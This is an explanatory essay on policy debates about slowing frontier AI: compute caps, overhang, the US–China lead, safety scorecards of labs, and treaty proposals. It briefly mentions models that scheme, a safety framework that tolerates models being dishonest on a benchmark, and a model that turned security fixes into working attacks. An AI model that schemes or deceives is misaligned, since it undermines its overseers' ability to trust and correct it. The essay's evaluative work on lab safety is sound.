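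On the other hand, growing revenue helped Anthropic and OpenAI expand so fast, which fits Stein-Perlman's feedback argument. So a cap strict enough to hurt their sales would leave fewer idle chips when it ended. A looser cap would leave more, but it would also have delayed progress less.

The size of the jump after a cap is lifted also depends on how high the cap is. The cap in Stein-Perlman's draft on the US government starts at 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and doubles every year. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model known to exceed even the starting level, in February 2025, when the limit would have been 4 × 10^26. Grok 4 would have slightly exceeded that limit, and the largest models of 2026 would be at about 1.6 times that year's limit. The cap would therefore have delayed very little so far, and lifting it now would cause very little of a jump. By 2028 the limit would be about a sixth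 of the 2 × 10^28 FLOP projected for the largest models, and a sudden repeal would start to allow a significant jump.

### Do limits make labs more efficient?

A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* worried about a different kind of jump. Researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for methods that use it. If they expected no increase, they would look for fundamentally more efficient methods, some of which might also work at larger scales. Once the cap ended, labs would have both these methods and larger computers.

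Stein-Perlman doubted that a cap on training compute would lead to a sudden jump later. For this to happen, he wrote, labs would have to shift staff or money from scaling to algorithms, or be making less algorithmic progress than they freely could. None of these seemed likely to him, and some algorithmic improvements only help at large scale. He added that he was not confident and that people at major labs could change his mind.

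Chinese labs have since worked under something like a cap, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with compute on the order of 10^24 FLOP, well below GPT-4's. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which saves a lot of computation. According to a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, DeepSeek lacked the compute for a model with many active parameters, so it compensated with a large total number. The model then did not fit on one server, and the company had to restrict each token to at most four servers to limit the traffic between them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that in April 2026 DeepSeek described its V4 as three to six months behind the leading models.

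Some of these savings carry over to larger models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* expects leading labs to make their models about as sparse as the Chinese ones by 2028, which would be equivalent to about doubling their compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment listing the techniques in openly published models, attributes another factor of about two to a single training method, Muon. The commenter's worry was therefore reasonable, but gains of this size are small compared with the 25-fold gap in the example. The Chinese case is also weak evidence about a global cap, because DeepSeek could learn from foreign labs that were free to scale up, and under a global cap there would be no such labs.

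OpenAI's experience counts more directly against Stein-Perlman's doubt. With GPT-5, it focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when reinforcement learning teaches it to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. So a lab can shift its effort from scale to better methods when the methods bring larger gains. But OpenAI did so without a cap, which fits his view that labs look for such gains anyway.

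### Is the largest training run still the right thing to measure?

Leading models improved faster during the lull in training compute. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reinforcement learning counts as training compute, but it began at about a hundredth of the pre-training budget, so labs could expand it many times over before a cap on the total had any effect. The computation a model does while in use would not count toward the cap. Belrose had pointed out in 2023 that better hardware would keep making existing models more capable during a pause, because letting them try many ideas and check their own work would become cheaper.

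If labs can use spare chips to get better answers while the cap is in force, the cap slows them down less. It also leaves less room for a sudden jump when it ends, which weakens the objection to the cap.

Algorithms matter in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about three each year, with a range of two to six. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. If a cap froze the size of the largest training run and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, or about 40% of the former rate on a logarithmic scale.

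Algorithmic progress might also slow under a cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models it as a product of investment in compute. The paper measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, judged by how long people need for them. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and under the model's assumptions, their growth rates must be proportional. If compute grew twofold a year instead of tenfold, the time horizon would grow at only about 30% of its former rate, and labs would have few unused ideas waiting when the cap ended. This supports the view that progress would then resume at its old rate rather than jump. But the result depends on the assumption that software cannot improve itself explosively without more compute, which is harder to take for granted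 now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

The result also concerns investment in compute generally, whereas a cap on single training runs would not restrict most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that training GPT-4.5 cost somewhat under $500 million. On these figures, a cap that blocked GPT-4.5 would have left more than nine tenths of the budget for experiments.

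Newer proposals therefore limit research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development. This would slow the search for better algorithms, though chips would still accumulate. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to let companies use a model for AI research only once some months, perhaps nine, have passed since it finished training. If a nine-month rule suddenly ended, the models doing the research would improve by nine months' worth of progress at once, however long the rule had been in force.

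## Would slowing down hand the lead to less careful developers?

A government's limit on AI research applies only to the companies it can regulate, and Stein-Perlman worried about what the others would do. *How to think about slowing AI* treats it as luck that the leading labs of 2023 were American and relatively careful, and he opposed a US moratorium partly because it would let other labs catch up.

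In forum comments from August 2023, Stein-Perlman raised this objection to most of what campaigners could realistically hope for. He wrote that a slowdown would probably do more harm than good if it was not global, ended too early, was easy to evade, or slowed the leading labs more than the rest. One reader was less worried because the leaders seemed far ahead and powerful AI might be only ten years away. Stein-Perlman replied that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over Meta, the start-up Inflection and others, and that he expected it to stay small.

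### Why more leading labs would be a problem

Stein-Perlman uses "multipolarity" to mean having many labs near the front, with little distance between them. It makes coordination harder. It can also put some labs beyond the reach of American regulation, which mattered to him because he thought AI safety advocates had more influence in Washington than elsewhere. Labs also help each other advance by publishing research, releasing models and leaking ideas.

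More labs would mean more risk even if they were all equally careful. If each lab with a dangerous model independently has a 5% chance of releasing it recklessly, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with three labs and 40% with ten. Stein-Perlman expected the newcomers to be less careful than the leaders, which would make the ten-lab figure higher.

Stein-Perlman prefers few labs, but others who want to slow AI have since worried about concentrating power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an EA Forum essay, warns that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. If governments can enforce a slowdown on everyone, having more labs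 is less dangerous and protects against one company or country ending up in control. Stein-Perlman's preference makes the most sense without such enforcement.

### How would American rules affect the American lead?

In *Cruxes on US lead*, Stein-Perlman noted that some safety practices barely slow labs down. If the leading labs already do what a rule requires, it does not slow them, but it does not make them much safer either. He often used "China" there to mean any foreign state, even Canada, and he thought China was very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily. A rule would shrink the US lead less if Chinese progress depended heavily on American research, since slowing the US would then slow China too.

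To judge how bad a smaller American lead would be, Stein-Perlman asked how far China was behind, whether export controls would keep chips from its labs, and how committed it would be to frontier AI with the chips it had. His impression was that leading American labs were "a lot" safer than leading Chinese ones. He also thought it would be moderately worse if China controlled powerful AI, but this mattered less to him than safety.

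Stein-Perlman considered two questions particularly important: whether the US could make foreign companies follow its rules, and whether labs could escape the rules by moving abroad. He did not know the answers and asked readers for help. One commenter suggested looking at where companies can build very large data centers. Canada and Mexico seemed like good options, but Canada might well adopt American rules if the US pushed. The largest sites now take about two years to build, so a lab that moved could not quickly replace its computing power, though it could rent some abroad. The US has not yet imposed a limit on training that would give labs a reason to move.

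Congress could also repeal a limit because China was catching up, and the US would then have used up its lead without getting lasting protection. Stein-Perlman therefore asked whether strong regulation would come later anyway, and whether it would be better for a rule to take effect only then.

He concluded that the US should adopt safety measures that do not affect speed, such as incident reporting, reporting of large training runs and safety features in hardware. He also thought it should avoid slowing the leading labs much, and should slow foreign progress through export controls, security standards and limits on publishing research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). He would change his mind if he learned that foreign labs were further behind, or the leading labs less safe relative to others, than he believed.

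### How large is the lead?

The three labs Stein-Perlman named in 2023 still lead. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third. Neither of the challengers he named, Inflection and Meta, has overtaken them. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and Meta is still competing.

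The closest challenger was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which Stein-Perlman had not named. In 2025 he thought it plausible that xAI's Grok 4 was the best model in the world, and he complained that xAI had not tested it for dangerous capabilities. So a less careful lab caught up, at least briefly, although nobody had slowed the leaders down. This shows that his fear was realistic, but also that careless labs can catch up without a slowdown.

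Measuring the distance to China is harder. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so many estimates compare open models with closed ones:

- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks.
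- In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.
- In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide. All of these estimates leave out models that the leading labs have not released.

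Open models were much further behind when Stein-Perlman was writing. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combines four benchmarks into one score. Meta's Llama 2, the leading open model of mid-2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was almost level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

A lab that is six months behind has roughly what the leaders had six months ago. If the leaders paused and it continued at their usual pace, it would catch up in six months. If half of its speed came from learning from American models and research, catching up would take a year. With a gap of three to ten months, Chinese labs working at full speed would therefore catch up during a one-year American pause. At half speed, they would catch up only if the gap was six months or less.

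Passing the leaders may also be harder than following them, because a follower knows which methods work, while a lab at the front has to run the experiments that fail. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. This supports Gloor's view that people overstate how easily others can catch up. But an American halt would give Chinese labs a chance to win customers from American labs, and with them revenue and feedback.

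The evidence on export controls is similarly mixed. Chinese labs have had to economize on chips, as DeepSeek's designs show, and they are still behind, though not by years. Nobody can observe how close they would be with unlimited chips. Limits on sharing model weights would now do less than Stein-Perlman hoped in 2023, because American rules cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing their own. These models can already be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users had received the updates.

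### Were the leading labs careful?

Stein-Perlman spent much of the next two years checking how careful leading AI companies were. With Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and others, he compared six companies' safety policies with 42 practices that the British government had published in October 2023. They found that the companies were not meeting the government's standard. In April 2024, he launched AI Lab Watch, a website that graded companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks.

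The table shows scores from the website's 2025 scorecard, in percent.

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 70 | 52 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 44 | 29 | 34 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning for dangerous AI | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
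| Preventing misuse | 14 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights and many of the scores were judgment calls. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Still, the three leaders were ahead of the others in most categories, especially in research and testing. Almost every company scored near zero in the categories closest to preventing a catastrophe. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the website in September 2025.

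In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman argued that the leading labs cited test results as evidence that their models were safe without explaining why the results showed this. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous biological capabilities. He also thought that companies' tests often understated what users would later be able to do with the models. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a Claude model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable.

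Two months later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards kept them safe. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman questioned these claims, including those about security against theft. He was harsher about xAI. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says the company's misalignment condition for releasing a model was that it be dishonest less than half the time on one benchmark, which he thought had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

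The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent review, came to similar conclusions. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got better than a C- for existential safety.

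The index partly contradicts Stein-Perlman's impression that American labs are a lot safer than Chinese ones. The top four companies are American, but the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai rank above xAI. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation, not to the companies' own initiative. But a lab that is careful because the law requires it may be as safe as one that is careful by choice. The index has limits as evidence, because the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, several panelists share its concerns, and the reviewers had less information on Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer its survey.

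Stein-Perlman's claim that the leading labs were safer than their rivals has held up better than any impression that they were safe in absolute terms. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. In 2023, he mentioned as a minor benefit of regulation that it might keep the leading labs from becoming much less safe, and that benefit now looks larger.

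### Is the lead worth protecting?

A careful lab's lead reduces risk only if the lab eventually uses it to delay a model or accept the alignment tax. In 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on better plans than on leaders' willingness "to do moderately costly things", and he thought the same of Anthropic. Leaders who won't make moderate sacrifices may not make the much larger one of giving up a lead at a critical time.

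This weakens the case for keeping the leading labs fast and strengthens the case for rules that apply to every leading lab, because such rules do not depend on any lab's willingness to fall behind. It does not make a partial slowdown a good idea, because replacing a lab that scores 14% on planning with one that scores zero is still a loss, though a smaller one than Stein-Perlman assumed in 2023.

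AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* questions the goal of a lasting American monopoly. It argues that China will inevitably develop advanced AI, even if it stays behind the US, and that Washington should therefore both compete and cooperate with it. On this view, slowing foreign progress can buy time for an agreement but cannot replace one. Stein-Perlman would probably have agreed, at least in part, since he wrote that international coordination mostly avoids the problem of slowing only the US.

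### What became of the treaty?

Stein-Perlman rated a strong global treaty as the best option, tied with two kinds of coordinated slowing. In November 2025, researchers published the full text of an example agreement that could slow or stop progress toward much more powerful AI for decades if necessary. They proposed introducing it in stages and described ways to find existing AI chips and monitor them. The agreement is far more detailed than anything in the sequence, but no government has adopted it.

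The US and China planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026. Beforehand, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both sides to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty. That September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, as saying, "We can't pause", because China would not.

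Stein-Perlman guessed that China would not follow American rules, but China's position may not be fixed, and it might accept rules it had helped to write. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China's planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, though neither statement was an offer to pause.

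On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is closer to the measures Stein-Perlman thought would slow developers only a little than to his treaty, which would stop dangerous AI.

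In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal that would apply only to the United States. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. If it passed without matching limits abroad, it would resemble the long American moratorium that Stein-Perlman expected foreign labs to outlast. In November, *Reason* magazine reported that one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. That ban would probably affect the leading labs most, because AI already does a growing share of their research.
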